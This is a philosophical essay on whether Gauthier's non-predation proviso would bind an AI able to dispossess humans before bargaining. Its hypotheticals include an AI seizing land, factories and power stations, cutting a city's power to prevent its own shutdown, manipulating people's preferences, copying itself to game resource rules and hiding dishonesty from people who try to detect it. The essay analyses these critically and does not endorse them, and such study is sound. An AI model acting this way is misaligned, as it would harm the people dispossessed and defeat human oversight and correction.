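# Would a rule against predation bind an AI that could dispossess humans before any bargain?

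## What is a non-predation proviso, and what would it mean for it to bind an AI?

A non-predation proviso bars parties from bringing to a bargain anything they gained by preying on the other parties. It belongs to contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. Its best-known version comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents with no concern for one another would still have reason to act morally. Gauthier had human beings in mind, but an advanced AI might be able to take land, energy, computing hardware or money from people before any agreement, and then offer them terms or nothing at all. Whether the proviso would restrain such an AI depends on what the proviso is for.

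### Why the starting point matters

Contractarians trace their approach to Thomas Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes it from contractualism, the Kantian approach of John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, which holds that moral principles must be justifiable to each person because each person commands respect. Contractarian parties instead pursue what they want, and accept limits on their own conduct only because others will accept limits in return. Jan Narveson, a contractarian cited in the entry, gave two motives for accepting these limits: other people can prey on us, and we can all gain by working with other people. A sufficiently powerful AI might lack one or both of these motives.

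An example adapted from one of Gauthier's illustrates the terms. Abel has $400 to invest and Mabel has $600. Their bank pays 5 per cent on accounts below $700 and 10 per cent on accounts of $700 or more. Investing alone, Abel would earn $20 and Mabel $30. A joint account would earn $100. The extra $50 is the cooperative surplus, which is what the parties can produce together beyond their total without cooperation. The disagreement point is what each would have if bargaining failed, here $420 for Abel and $630 for Mabel. The initial bargaining position is what each party counts as having when bargaining starts, and it is the baseline for measuring gains. In this case, where neither has preyed on the other, the disagreement point and the initial bargaining position are the same.

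To divide the surplus, Gauthier measures what each party gives up. Let u\* be a party's initial bargaining position, u# the most it could claim (its own holdings plus the whole surplus) and u what a proposed deal would give it. The party's relative concession is then

(u# − u) / (u# − u\*).

For Gauthier, a rational bargain makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Abel and Mabel each need the other to produce any surplus, so each concedes half of it and takes $25. Abel leaves with $445 and Mabel with $655.

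Suppose that Abel robs Mabel of $200 the night before. Abel has $600 and Mabel $400, the surplus is still $50, and the formula again awards each of them $25. Abel leaves with $655 and Mabel with $445, an exact reversal. The bargaining itself involved nothing improper, and Mabel has good reason to sign, since refusing would leave her with $420. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, raise this difficulty about bargaining from real-life situations, where earlier predation can make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly anyone would call just. The formula takes u\* as given, however a party came by it. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, argues more generally that bargaining is likely to carry unfairness at the start into the outcome, and quotes Gauthier's statement that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

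A non-predation proviso deals with this by separating the disagreement point from the initial bargaining position. The disagreement point includes the $200 Abel stole, because he would still have it if talks failed. The proviso leaves the money out of the initial bargaining position, so the parties divide the surplus as though the robbery had never happened.

### Three candidate starting points

Some contractarians exclude gains from predation from the starting point of the bargain, but the economist James Buchanan starts from the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, including coercion. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, describes Buchanan's simplified version, in which two people each receive a fixed quantity of one scarce good. Each can spend effort on taking some of the other's share and on defending their own. In time they reach a stable result, which Buchanan calls the natural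 distribution. Both would then gain from a truce, because it would free the effort they had spent on taking and defending.

Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben each receive ten units a day, and Ann is the better fighter. After raids and defence, Ann ends each day with thirteen units and Ben with five, because fighting uses up the other two. A truce saves those two units. If they bargain from the natural distribution of thirteen and five and split the saving equally, Ann gets fourteen and Ben six. Ben then hands Ann four of his ten units every day, and she no longer has to do anything to get them.

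A harsher proposal starts from the threat point, the outcome that would follow if each party carried out its most effective threat. Gauthier associates it with the economist John Harsanyi, while Torek credits the mathematician John Nash. Unlike Buchanan's proposal, it allows threats that would lose the threatener more than they gain. Suppose Ann could destroy everything Ben has, but doing so would leave her with nine units and Ben with none. She would never do this for its own sake, because she prefers thirteen units to nine. But she still benefits from using that outcome as the starting point for a bargain, because the surplus counted from nine and zero is eleven units, and half of it raises her to fourteen and a half.

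Gauthier objects to both proposals for much the same reason, that they let people set the terms by coercion. He thinks rational cooperation in Buchanan's world lets each person keep what falls on them.

| Starting point | Ann and Ben at the start | After an equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution (Buchanan) | 13 and 5 | 14 and 6 |
| Threat point (Harsanyi) | 9 and 0 | 14.5 and 5.5 |
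| No predation (Gauthier) | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

In the last row there is no surplus to divide, since peace is already the starting point. Torek doubts that Gauthier's rule produces the result in that row. The bargaining procedure is the same in all three rows, and all of Ann's advantage in the first two comes from her capacity to hurt Ben. Rawls criticized this kind of result as "to each according to his threat advantage".

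### What Gauthier's proviso says

Gauthier calls his rule the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's condition that a person who takes land from the commons by working it must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read this condition as ensuring that nobody's acquisitions make others worse off. Gauthier keeps that reading but extends it from the acquisition of land and goods to all interaction among people who hope to cooperate. He also weakens it by allowing a person to harm others when the only alternative is to be harmed instead.

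The book words the rule in two ways. On page 203 the proviso forbids "worsening the situation of others", unless a person has no other way to escape a loss of their own. On page 205 it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Gauthier offers the second wording as a convenient restatement of the first, and Hubin and Lambeth think the second is perhaps the clearest he gives. Torek explains that when someone can escape a loss only by imposing one, the proviso still requires them to keep the imposed loss as small as they can.

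Everything then turns on what "worsening" means, and Gauthier's measure is an unusual one. He does not compare your situation now with your situation yesterday, or with what you deserve. He compares it with what you could expect if I were absent. This is the no-interaction baseline: what a party would have if the other party were absent altogether. Hubin and Lambeth spell out the two comparisons it requires, with better and worse defined by each party's own expected utility. An act x by A breaks the proviso when both of these hold:

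- B is worse off with A doing x than B would be in A's absence.
- A is better off with the outcome of x than A would be in B's absence.

Gauthier gives the example of a farmer who cultivates a plot and a stranger who seizes the crop. The seizure worsens the farmer's situation, since the farmer would have eaten the crop if the stranger had been absent. The stranger is also better off because the farmer exists, since there would otherwise have been no crop to seize. Both conditions hold, so the seizure violates the proviso. The proviso permits an act if either condition fails, which leads to some awkward counterexamples.

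By this measure, the proviso requires little. It imposes no duty to help, because failing to better someone's situation is different from worsening it. Each party bargains with the abilities they would have had alone, and Lehning stresses that the rule allows inequality because it takes real differences between people as its base. An AI could therefore comply fully and still use its advantages in speed, skill and knowledge to bargain hard. It would have to give up only what it had gained by preying on the people it was bargaining with.

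The proviso is an odd rule to find in a theory of morals by agreement, since nobody agrees to it. In Gauthier's scheme, the rights that follow from it come before the bargain and are never its product. Lehning finds this a poor fit and would prefer two contracts, one to settle what each party owns and another to divide the gains. That seems only to move the problem back a step, because the first contract would need a starting point of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general problem for contractarians. If they use a moral norm to correct the initial situation, it becomes unclear what the agreement adds, and if they use none, the strong may simply get whatever their threats can win them. Gauthier responds by denying that the proviso rests on a prior moral commitment. He argues that self-interested agents who want cooperation would accept it anyway, because bargains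 that reward past coercion do not last.

### The masters and the slaves

He makes the case with a parable, which begins on page 190. A group of masters lives off the labour of a group of slaves. Keeping the slaves obedient is expensive, and the expense benefits nobody. The masters therefore propose to free the slaves and give up the means of coercing them. In return, the former slaves will go on providing the masters with a life of ease, voluntarily and on better terms than before. Both sides would be better off than under slavery, and the slaves accept.

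Once they are free, the former slaves see no reason to keep to terms that reflect what the masters could extract by force. They stop handing over goods and labour that they would never have offered to equals, and the two groups end up on the terms they would have reached without coercion. Gauthier concludes that the original deal was never rational, since it is not rational to make a bargain that the other side will have no reason to keep. If the masters want willing cooperation, they must start from a position without coercion.

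Gauthier argues that if the masters threatened to bring slavery back, the threat would be unreal, because returning to the old regime would leave them worse off too. He adds, in Torek's summary, that rewarding people for past predation would encourage others to prey first and bargain afterwards.

The former slaves can dismiss the masters' threat to restore slavery only if carrying it out would leave the masters worse off than accepting the former slaves' terms. Suppose twelve units are available when nobody wastes effort on force. Under slavery the masters get five, the slaves get one, and coercion uses up the other six. The masters propose to end slavery and split those six equally, which would give them eight units and the former slaves four. If the two groups had instead started uncoerced with four units each, an equal split of the surplus would have given each group six. When the former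 slaves insist on six, the masters accept, because six units in peace is better than five under slavery. But if coercion took less effort, so that slavery gave the masters seven units, they would do better by restoring it than by accepting six. The threat would then be believable, and the former slaves would have a reason to keep giving the masters more than half. Gauthier recognized that lopsided arrangements can persist, and listed differences in technology among the things that sustain them. The parable works against masters who must spend a lot of effort on force and have already put down their weapons, and an AI need not resemble them in either respect.

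### Three senses of "bind", and two kinds of AI

People who ask whether the proviso would bind an AI could be asking about coverage, reason, or restraint. Coverage is whether the rule applies to what the AI does, so that a seizure counts as a violation. Reason is whether the AI has grounds to comply, given its own goals. Restraint is whether the AI in fact holds back. The parable concerns only the second of these, whether agents have reason to accept the proviso.

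A rule can apply to someone who has little reason to follow it, and they may or may not follow it. Customs law covers a smuggler's cargo whatever the smuggler thinks of it. If nobody inspects the harbour, the smuggler may have little reason to declare the cargo. Whether the smuggler declares it anyway depends on habit, nerves and the coastguard. An AI's reasons and behaviour could differ as widely. Engineers might keep a system from seizing anything by denying it the means, even if it had every reason to try. Another system might have excellent reasons to respect people's holdings but seize them anyway, because its training gave it dispositions that did not follow its reasons.

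Whether a rule applies to an agent and whether the agent has reason to follow it are harder to separate in Gauthier's theory than in customs law. A state can apply its statutes to people who gain nothing from them, whereas the proviso's authority comes entirely from the cooperation it makes possible. Torek emphasises that, for Gauthier, accepting the constraint is rational only in so far as one expects beneficial cooperation with others. Gauthier says that nobody may bring to the bargain what they acquired by taking advantage of another person, but he immediately narrows this to taking advantage "of any other co-operator". On this account, an agent that expects no cooperation from its victims has broken no rule that applies to it. To show that the proviso gives reasons even to agents who do expect cooperation, Gauthier relies on constrained maximizers, agents disposed to keep fair agreements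 with others who share that disposition, even when they would gain more by breaking one.

An AI's goals need not include human welfare, so the question concerns self-interest in a wide sense. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, uses the word "egoist" in this sense, to mean someone whose interests, whatever they are, have no necessary link with the interests of others.

Such an AI might be in either of two positions. In the seize-then-trade case, it can dispossess people before any agreement exists, but would gain from their cooperation afterwards. For example, it might be able to take over a country's power stations and chip factories in a week, yet get far more out of them over the following decades with willing technicians than with frightened or absent ones. It has one of Narveson's two motives, the hope of gain, but lacks the other, the fear of predation. In the self-sufficient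 case, the AI never needs humans. An AI's independence is the share of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation, and for a self-sufficient AI that share is 100%. It has nothing to gain from cooperation, and if people cannot hurt it either, it has neither motive. A single system might also move from the first position to the second as its machines took over the technicians' work. It would then have struck a bargain while it needed people, and would have to decide whether to keep it when it no longer did.

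## Which seizures would the proviso forbid?

A seizure breaks Gauthier's proviso only if it meets two conditions. The victim must be worse off than if the taker were absent (the harm condition), and the taker must be better off than if the victim were absent (the gain condition). An AI could take a great deal from people while meeting only one of these conditions.

### Harm without advantage

On page 211 of his book, Gauthier illustrates a permitted harm with two people who fish the same river. The upstream fisher dumps waste that kills many of the fish in the other's stretch. The harm condition holds, but the gain condition does not, because the upstream fisher would have dumped the same waste and been just as well off if the other had not been there. Gauthier concludes that the polluter has not taken advantage of anyone. Hubin and Lambeth suspect that this conclusion would have shocked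 Locke, and that many readers would think it shows the rule is too weak.

An AI could do a lot of damage without breaking the proviso. Suppose it cools its data centres with a river until the towns downstream have no water. It would have used the river in the same way if nobody had ever lived there, so it gains nothing from the towns. As Torek points out, the principle lets people inflict great harm so long as they do no better than they would have done if the victim had been absent.

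This changes once the two fishers intend to trade. The pollution cuts the downstream catch, so the downstream fisher wants to buy more fish, and the polluter profits from the harm. In Torek's account, Gauthier therefore requires anyone entering a market to compensate others in full for the costs they impose. An AI that hoped to sell desalinated water to the towns would have to compensate them for draining their river, but it would owe them nothing if it wanted nothing from them.

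### Ore, sunlight and machinery

Unlike someone who fouls a river, an AI that seizes land ends up holding what it took, but the proviso counts this as a gain only if the AI has more than it would have had without humans. Suppose that, with no humans present, an AI would have the use of 100 units of ore and sunlight. Humans occupy 70 of them, which leaves it with 30. If it seizes the 70, people are far worse off than they would be in its absence, but the AI has the same 100 units it would have had in theirs. By Gauthier's measure it has not bettered its situation, so the wording seems to permit the seizure. If it also seizes factories and machines that people built, worth another 20 units to it, it reaches 120. It could not have had those 20 without people, so both conditions hold and the proviso forbids it from taking the factories and machines.

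Gauthier would leave Ann and Ben with ten units each, and Torek doubts this for the same reason. If Ben did not exist, the units that fall on him would land on the ground and Ann would eventually find them. Taking them from Ben leaves her no better off than she would be without him, so the proviso does not forbid it.

What people have built is less safe than the ore example suggests, because the order of the seizures matters. If the AI takes the machinery first, it goes from 30 units to 50, still well short of 100, so the gain condition fails again. Torek describes someone who has to farm poor land because another person already cultivates the good land. She may take part of his crop without compensating him, up to the amount she loses through his presence, and if he farms badly that may be all of it. In a variant, she is allergic to corn but seizes it anyway and burns it to put the minerals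 into her own soil. An AI that melted down a factory for the metal would be in much the same position. It may take whatever brings it up to 100 units, in any form, and people can count on keeping only the 20 units of value they added, which may not be enough to live on.

The allowance also grows with the AI's abilities. An AI that could have used only 40 units by itself would have a baseline of 40 and would be allowed to take 10. An AI that could have covered the planet with solar panels would be allowed to take nearly everything.

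The AI still has no right to what it takes. People who have lost the 70 units are worse off than they would be without the AI, so they may resist, or take the units back, on the same grounds. Torek concludes that Gauthier's principle gives people extensive liberties to use things but few rights against interference. The two sides are free to compete, and they might settle into a truce in which each mostly defends what it is using. They would keep that truce out of prudence rather than moral obligation, and people's liberty to resist would be worth little against a much stronger AI.

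Gauthier's summary of his argument appears to forbid a seizure that his wording of the proviso permits. In a passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he says that nobody should enter the bargain worse off than in "a no-social context of no interaction". People who have lost 70 units are worse off than that. But if they keep the 70, the AI is also worse off, because it has 30 units instead of 100. The two baselines add up to at least 170 units, and there are only 100 to share. When resources are too scarce for everyone to start with what they would have had alone, someone has to accept less, and the summary does not settle who.

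### Exclusive possession

A later stage of Gauthier's theory, in which he derives rights from the proviso, looks more promising for people. *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (Saar, 2021) sets out the test he uses. A person has a right to do something if doing it does not violate the proviso but someone else's interference would. Gauthier uses this test to argue first for rights over one's own body and powers, then for rights over the effects of one's labour, and finally for rights to exclusive possession of land and goods.

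Gauthier illustrates exclusive possession with Eve, who lives on an island that several families use in common and wants part of it for her family alone. He now compares the other islanders' situation with what they had under common use, rather than with what they would have had in Eve's absence. If she claimed so much land that they became worse off than before, her claim would fail. But secure possession lets her farm more intensively, so she can live on a smaller area. The others get the rest of the island and can trade with her for her produce. Her claim then leaves nobody worse off, while anyone who restored common use would benefit at the expense of most of the others.

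By this standard an AI could not claim all 100 units for itself, since people would lose what they got from common use. If common use gave them the benefit of 70 units, the AI could claim 60, leave them 40, and give them goods worth at least as much to them as the missing 30. The test protects their standard of living but not their land. Even that protection depends on what they had before, because, as Lehning explains, each stage must leave everyone with as much as they could expect from the previous one. If an AI has already used its earlier liberty to occupy everything, people can expect nothing from common use, so its exclusive title would leave them no worse off.

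Torek thinks the argument about Eve fails anyway. "Exclusive use" could mean that the others have a duty to keep off her land, or only that they do keep off. In the first case, Gauthier is asking whether a duty violates the proviso, but only actions can violate it. For the second case, Torek imagines an islander called Proudhon who takes some of Eve's produce and compensates her for her labour and for the use she had intended. Eve is no worse off than if Proudhon did not exist. The other islanders may lose some of the benefits of her efficient farming, but Proudhon gains nothing from their presence. Torek concludes that Proudhon does not violate the proviso, so Eve has no exclusive right.

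An AI could treat every landowner on Earth as Proudhon treats Eve. Gauthier distinguishes full compensation, which leaves the owner no worse off, from market compensation, which matches what the owner could get by selling. Suppose a harvest is worth $5,000 to the farmer and $50,000 to the AI. In a market, the farmer could hold out for part of the $45,000 difference. Under full compensation, the AI pays $5,000 and takes the harvest whether or not the farmer agrees. This is still a seizure, but a much milder one than taking the 70 units and paying nothing.

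Even a sound argument for Eve would not give anyone permanent title. In a review of Gijs van Donselaar's 2009 book *The Right to Exploit*, published under the same title, Wolff endorses the book's argument that the proviso is inconsistent with permanent property rights, because the most efficient use of a resource keeps changing. The arrival of an AI that could get ten times as much out of farmland would be a very large change of that kind.

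### The baseline for an AI that people made

The ore example assumes that the AI could exist without humans. Since human engineers build AI systems, it is unclear what an AI would have "in the absence of humans". Hubin and Lambeth raise the general problem of how long an absence to imagine in a note. If a child's parents had never existed, the child would not exist either, so parents could treat their children appallingly without making them worse off than in the parents' absence. If we imagine only a momentary absence, the proviso becomes so strict that it forbids ordinary competition. When two people compete for an object, the loser would have done better had the winner been away that day, and the winner may gain security or reputation from beating somebody.

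In the case of an AI, people are in the parents' position, and it is unclear what the AI they created would have without them. The verdict on the ore example depends on this.

| What "no humans" means | The AI's baseline | It seizes the 70 units | It then seizes the machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans never existed, so neither did the AI | 0 | Breaks the proviso | Breaks the proviso |
| Humans never existed, but the AI somehow did | 100 | Complies | Breaks the proviso |
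| Humans vanish tonight and leave everything behind | 120 | Complies | Complies |

A baseline of zero protects people best and is arguably the most literal reading, but it forbids much more than seizure. Even the AI's original 30 units exceed zero, so it would break the proviso by running on any electricity that people would otherwise have used. Human children would also have nothing without their parents, so a child who exhausts its parents would break the proviso too. If the baseline is instead what the AI would have if humans vanished tonight, it includes everything they made, and the proviso gives people no protection.

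The choice of baseline also decides whether people may live off an AI. Van Donselaar defines parasitism using Gauthier's two conditions. Wolff observes that a poor widow supported by a tax on the rich would count as a parasite under this definition, unless its restriction to property relations excludes taxation. People who lived on a tax on an AI's output would face the same charge if the AI's baseline were 100 units and the tax left it with fewer. If its baseline were zero, the tax would not leave it worse off than it would be without them, and they would be doing nothing wrong.

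The baseline for people raises a similar difficulty. If an AI had spent decades making people richer, and we compare their situation with a world in which it never existed, it could take back everything it had added without meeting the harm condition. *Does She Exploit or Doesnt She* (2024) objects more broadly to van Donselaar's definition because in a large number of plausible cases nobody can know whether exploitation exists. But with a created agent, even complete information about the AI would not settle which kind of absence to use as the baseline.

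### Shutdown and the missing proportionality test

Gauthier's proviso allows people to harm others to avoid a loss of their own. Saar explains that Gauthier made this exception because one cannot require rational people who take no interest in one another to accept losses for each other's sake. Hubin and Lambeth object that the exception has no proportionality test, so in what they call "tough situations" a person may impose any loss on others, however large, to escape a slight one.

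Suppose engineers plan to switch an AI off for an hour, and it can stop them only by cutting the power to a city. The shutdown would set the AI back one unit out of 100, while the blackout would set the residents back 70. Without humans, nobody would have switched the AI off, so it is avoiding a fall below its baseline, and the exception seems to cover it. On Torek's reading, the AI would still have to keep the harm as small as possible, and could not black out the city if disabling one switch would do. But that duty doesn't limit how harmful the least harmful means may be. A baseline of zero would remove the excuse, because switching the AI off would only return it to what it would have had without people.

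Hubin and Lambeth believe that an adequate proviso would include some proportionality requirement, though they do not develop one. Such a requirement would need a way to compare losses. Saar explains that the unit and the zero point are arbitrary in the theory of utility that Gauthier uses, so saying that the city loses seventy times as much as the AI means nothing without a common scale. One could instead measure each loss as a fraction of what that party has at stake, much as Gauthier measures concessions. The AI would then lose a hundredth and the city perhaps everything. However one measured the losses, the test would require a self-interested agent to bear an avoidable loss for the sake of others, which Gauthier's exception was meant to prevent.

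The proviso can also restrict the engineers. Hubin and Lambeth consider someone who punishes an offender and so deters other people from attacking. If the punisher ends up better off than if the offender had never existed, as may happen, and the offender ends up worse off than without the punisher, the punishment violates the proviso. Engineers who shut down a thieving AI and so deterred other systems from stealing could violate it too. Hubin and Lambeth suggest reading the proviso as part of an ideal theory, an account of what justice requires when everyone complies with it. That avoids the absurd verdict, but then the proviso does not cover what people may do about an AI that has already seized something.

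### When something worse was coming

Hubin and Lambeth imagine an area with only two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other even worse. If the less cruel owner were absent, the other would own all the slaves, so the less cruel owner's slaves are better off with their owner present. The harm condition is therefore not met, and the proviso permits an obvious case of the parasitism it was meant to rule out.

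Suppose two AI systems could each seize everything people have. One would leave them 10 units to live on and the other none. If the milder system gets there first, people have 10 units instead of none, so it has not worsened their situation. If both would leave people with nothing, neither makes them worse off, because the other would have done the same. Any AI in a race to seize resources could use this excuse, provided its rivals were at least as bad.

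Comparing people's situation with a world that contains neither system would remove the excuse, but it is hard to say in general whom the comparison should leave out. Leaving out everyone who would have preyed on the victims requires an account of predation, which the proviso was supposed to provide. Leaving out all AI systems avoids this circularity but gives odd results. An AI that charged people five units to stop a rival from taking 70 would count as having made them worse off, since without any AI they would have kept all 70. Hubin and Lambeth do not attempt a repair, and proceed as though someone could find one.

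The harm condition can also fail when no rival is involved. Wolff gives the example of a passing boat owner who will rescue a drowning person only in exchange for all that person's property. Many people would call that exploitation, but the drowning person would have been worse off had the boat not come by. An AI with the only treatment for a deadly epidemic could acquire all the land on Earth in the same way, through signed contracts, and still comply with the proviso. Saar cites a related objection from James Fishkin, that some blatant examples of coercion do not count as coercion under the proviso.

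### Changing what people want

Gauthier measures better and worse by each party's own preferences. Another of Hubin and Lambeth's examples shows why he needs to. Dr. Demento gives people a drug that puts them in a trance for eight hours and leaves them fully rested. At night he makes them work in his laboratory and sexually abuses them, and they never find out. Nothing in their experience is worse than it would have been without him, so the proviso can condemn him only because they would prefer not to be used in this way. An AI that ran its own work on people's idle computers overnight would be a much milder case of the same kind.

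But a party can escape the rule by changing other people's preferences. Hubin and Lambeth describe a father, Manny, who stunts his children's development and trains them to want only to serve him. Their preferences are better satisfied than they would be in his absence, so under the rule he has not worsened their situation. An AI could likewise spend twenty years persuading people to want small lives that need few resources, under its care, and then take the 70 units with their consent.

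Gauthier has a partial defence. In Saar's account, Gauthier counts only considered preferences, meaning those that a person holds with adequate experience of the possible outcomes and would not change on reflection. Manny's children, who have known nothing else, might fail that test. But the test restricts only how people hold their preferences, not what they prefer, so people could pass even if they had tried independence and an AI had then patiently talked them out of wanting it.

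The obvious fix is to judge the seizure by the preferences people had before the AI influenced them. Hubin and Lambeth give an example that shows a problem with counting preferences nobody holds any more. A religious sect, now extinct, believed obsidian was sacred and wanted nobody ever to use it. Someone makes an arrowhead from a piece of obsidian and enjoys flouting the sect's wishes. If the sect's preferences still count, this violates the proviso. A narrower fix would disregard only those changes in preference that the taker caused by manipulation. That would require a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which counting satisfied preferences does not provide.

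### Repairs that would cover land and ore

Closing these loopholes would still allow the simplest seizure, in which an AI takes the 70 units to get back to 100. A baseline of zero would forbid it, but would also forbid nearly everything else the AI does. Nozick's proviso is stricter than Gauthier's but more selective than a zero baseline. Someone whose appropriation would worsen the situation of others may go ahead only if they compensate those others, whatever losses they would otherwise suffer themselves. The AI would have to give compensation for the 70 units or make do with 30. This asks a self-interested agent to stay well below what it could have had alone, and it is already hard to show that such an agent has reason to accept Gauthier's weaker rule. Nozick's proviso also doesn't count the loss that people suffer when there is less left for them to appropriate, so an AI that reached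 the seabed or the asteroids first would not have to compensate them for that loss.

Torek doubts that Nozick's wider ban on aggression would secure people's holdings. Seizing raw materials that another person is using, without touching that person, is not obviously aggression. If worsening someone's position were enough to make it aggression, people would already be aggressors against the AI, since they occupy ore it could have used. Nozick also argues that private property leaves people better off because it is efficient. Torek replies that the efficiency of the system as a whole neither shows that any particular claim leaves everyone else no worse off nor settles who owns what.

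Torek suggests counting interference with someone's ongoing use of land or goods as aggression. This would protect the 70 units directly, since people are using them and the AI only could have used them. But it makes the ban on aggression less plausible as a basic principle, and it requires a precise account of "use". The account would have to specify whether a town is using the minerals beneath it, and whether people use a forest by leaving it alone. To match ordinary property rights, it would also have to count keeping something in order to sell it or give it away as use. Torek argues that the principle would then already contain the property rules it was supposed to justify.

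Van Donselaar proposes dividing scarce resources by what he calls the rule of Maimonides, under which each claimant receives an equal amount or their full claim, whichever is smaller. Wolff finds this a neat way to stop people from claiming things only to charge others for them, but objects that it leaves the needy to rely on charity or starve. An AI could also exploit the rule by copying itself. Suppose there are 100 units, and seven people claim 10 each while one AI claims all 100. The people receive their full claims, and the AI gets the remaining 30. If the AI then makes 92 copies of itself, each also claiming 100 units, every claimant receives one unit, and the people's total falls from 70 to seven.

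## Why would a self-interested agent keep the proviso before any agreement exists?

Gauthier's proviso is weak, but it still requires an agent to give up gains before anyone has promised it anything in return. Gauthier contrasts his project with that of Rawls, who used principles of rational choice to build a theory of justice. Gauthier wants moral principles to be among the principles that a rational actor would use in choosing. He therefore cannot defend the proviso by appealing to decency, and has to show that agents who prey on others lose by doing so, whatever their goals are.

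His argument has four steps:

1. Cooperation pays. Agents who can rely on one another produce more than they could separately, so each has reason to want to take part.
2. Others cooperate only with agents they can read as constrained maximizers. An agent known to break agreements whenever that pays gets no offers.
3. Rational agents refuse terms that build in earlier predation. They want a nearly fair share, measured from a starting point that leaves out whatever the other side took.
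4. An agent that wants cooperation must therefore refrain from predation beforehand, because it will have to give back what it takes or go without a deal.

Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that a predator has a second chance, since it can compensate its victims before the bargaining starts. Gauthier keeps the proviso but says he must "subordinate" it to mutual benefit, so it shapes the starting point only as far as cooperation still leaves every party better off than it would be without cooperating. If applying the proviso in full would leave the stronger party with less than it already gets by force, the proviso does not apply in full, which matters a great deal when one party can seize everything.

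### When keeping agreements pays

Gauthier's case for keeping agreements starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, illustrates it with two armed people in Hobbes's state of nature who must each decide whether to give up the use of force. Each would most like to exploit a disarmed opponent, then to live in peace, then to live in a state of war, and would least like to disarm alone. Promising to disarm does not help, because neither can force the other to keep the promise or bind themselves to keep their own.

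Straightforward maximizers, who do whatever benefits them most at each choice, stay armed. A constrained maximizer is willing to play her part in a joint plan if it would leave her at least as well off as general non-cooperation and give her something close to a fair share. She plays her part only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, allowing for the people she expects to cheat. This keeps her from being a dupe, but she does not ask whether cheating would benefit her even more. Her behaviour departs from conventional game theory, and Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, finds it closer to Thomas Schelling's and D. H. Hodgson's accounts of how people coordinate.

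The disposition benefits an agent only if other people can detect it. In an early version of his theory, Gauthier implicitly assumed that they always could, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out. Gauthier later assumed only that agents are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

How well must they read one another? Score the outcomes 0 for the victim of exploitation, u' for no cooperation, u'' for cooperation and 1 for the exploiter. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one who fails to notice. An agent gets u' unless it cooperates or one party exploits the other, so a constrained maximizer can expect

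u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer improves on u' only by exploiting a constrained one, and can expect

u' + rq(1 − u').

Being a constrained maximizer therefore pays when

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The fraction (1 − u')/(u'' − u') compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side accounts for the risk of meeting a straightforward maximizer, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. The thresholds below assume that u' is 1/3 and u'' is 2/3.

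| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.11 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 11 |

In the last row, even constrained maximizers who always recognised each other would need to miss fewer than one straightforward maximizer in eleven.

Reading dispositions slightly better than chance is not enough, because exploiting someone is worth more than cooperating with them, which makes (1 − u')/(u'' − u') always greater than 1. If people trusted a dishonest AI as often as an honest one, p and q would be equal and the AI would never gain by being honest, whatever the payoffs. The AI's own skill at reading people matters less. If nobody could ever exploit it, the term for that risk would drop out of the condition, but with the payoffs above people would still have to trust an honest AI more than twice as often as a dishonest one. The threshold rises without limit as the value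 of cooperation to the AI falls toward the value of going without it, so the argument is weak for an AI that has almost nothing to gain from people.

Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says how much it would help to be able to spot other people's dispositions, but little about whether people have this skill or how it develops. Gauthier's answer is that everyone has reason to improve at it, since better detection makes cooperation more profitable. But cheats have just as much reason to hide better. Uzan-Milofsky adds that detection is useless unless cooperators can exclude the cheats they find, and asks how anyone would keep a known cheat off the roads, and at what cost. People might refuse to sell electricity to an untrustworthy AI, but they could hardly stop it from using research they had already published.

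Even if a disposition is worth having, it may not be rational to act on it. A sailor might benefit from a reputation for a violent temper, because nobody would dare to cheat him at cards, and still have no good reason to start any particular fight. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements, it is rational to keep them, even when cheating would be safe. For an AI, this is partly a question of engineering. If it could rewrite its dispositions as easily as its plans, it might be a sincere constrained maximizer only until cheating was to its advantage. People would then need to know both what its disposition was and how long it would last.

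### Refusing unfair terms

All this gives an agent a reason to keep its agreements, but not yet a reason to leave other people's property alone before any agreement exists. An AI could seize every port in a country, then become a sincere constrained maximizer and offer perfectly reliable contracts that counted the ports as its own. Gauthier's argument requires people to refuse such contracts even when signing would leave them better off than they were just after the seizure.

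Gauthier distinguishes between two ways of being trustworthy. Broadly compliant agents join any scheme that leaves them better off than general non-cooperation. Narrowly compliant agents join only if the scheme gives them at least a fair share. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out the argument for narrow compliance. If most people would accept any gain, however small, others would benefit from demanding most of the gains, and the broadly compliant would get very little. Those others would gain nothing by making the same demand of people who refuse unfair terms.

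Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman object that each person would still do better to be broadly compliant. Refusing unfair offers discourages others from making them, which benefits everyone, but only the refusers lose the deals, and one more refuser hardly changes the number of greedy agents. Suppose an AI has seized all the farmland and offers each farmer a tenancy slightly better than destitution. If it needs farmers, they would do best to hold out together for a fair share, but each of them gains by signing while the neighbours hold out.

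Koons proposes that people who refuse unfair terms should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts them. He calls this disposition recursively narrow compliance. An agent who has it joins a scheme only if it gets at least a fair share and every other member has the same disposition. This definition refers to itself, but Koons shows that it can be built up in levels without vicious circularity. Agents at the first level refuse unfair terms, and agents at each later level also refuse to deal with anyone outside the previous level. An agent has the full disposition if it meets the requirement at every level.

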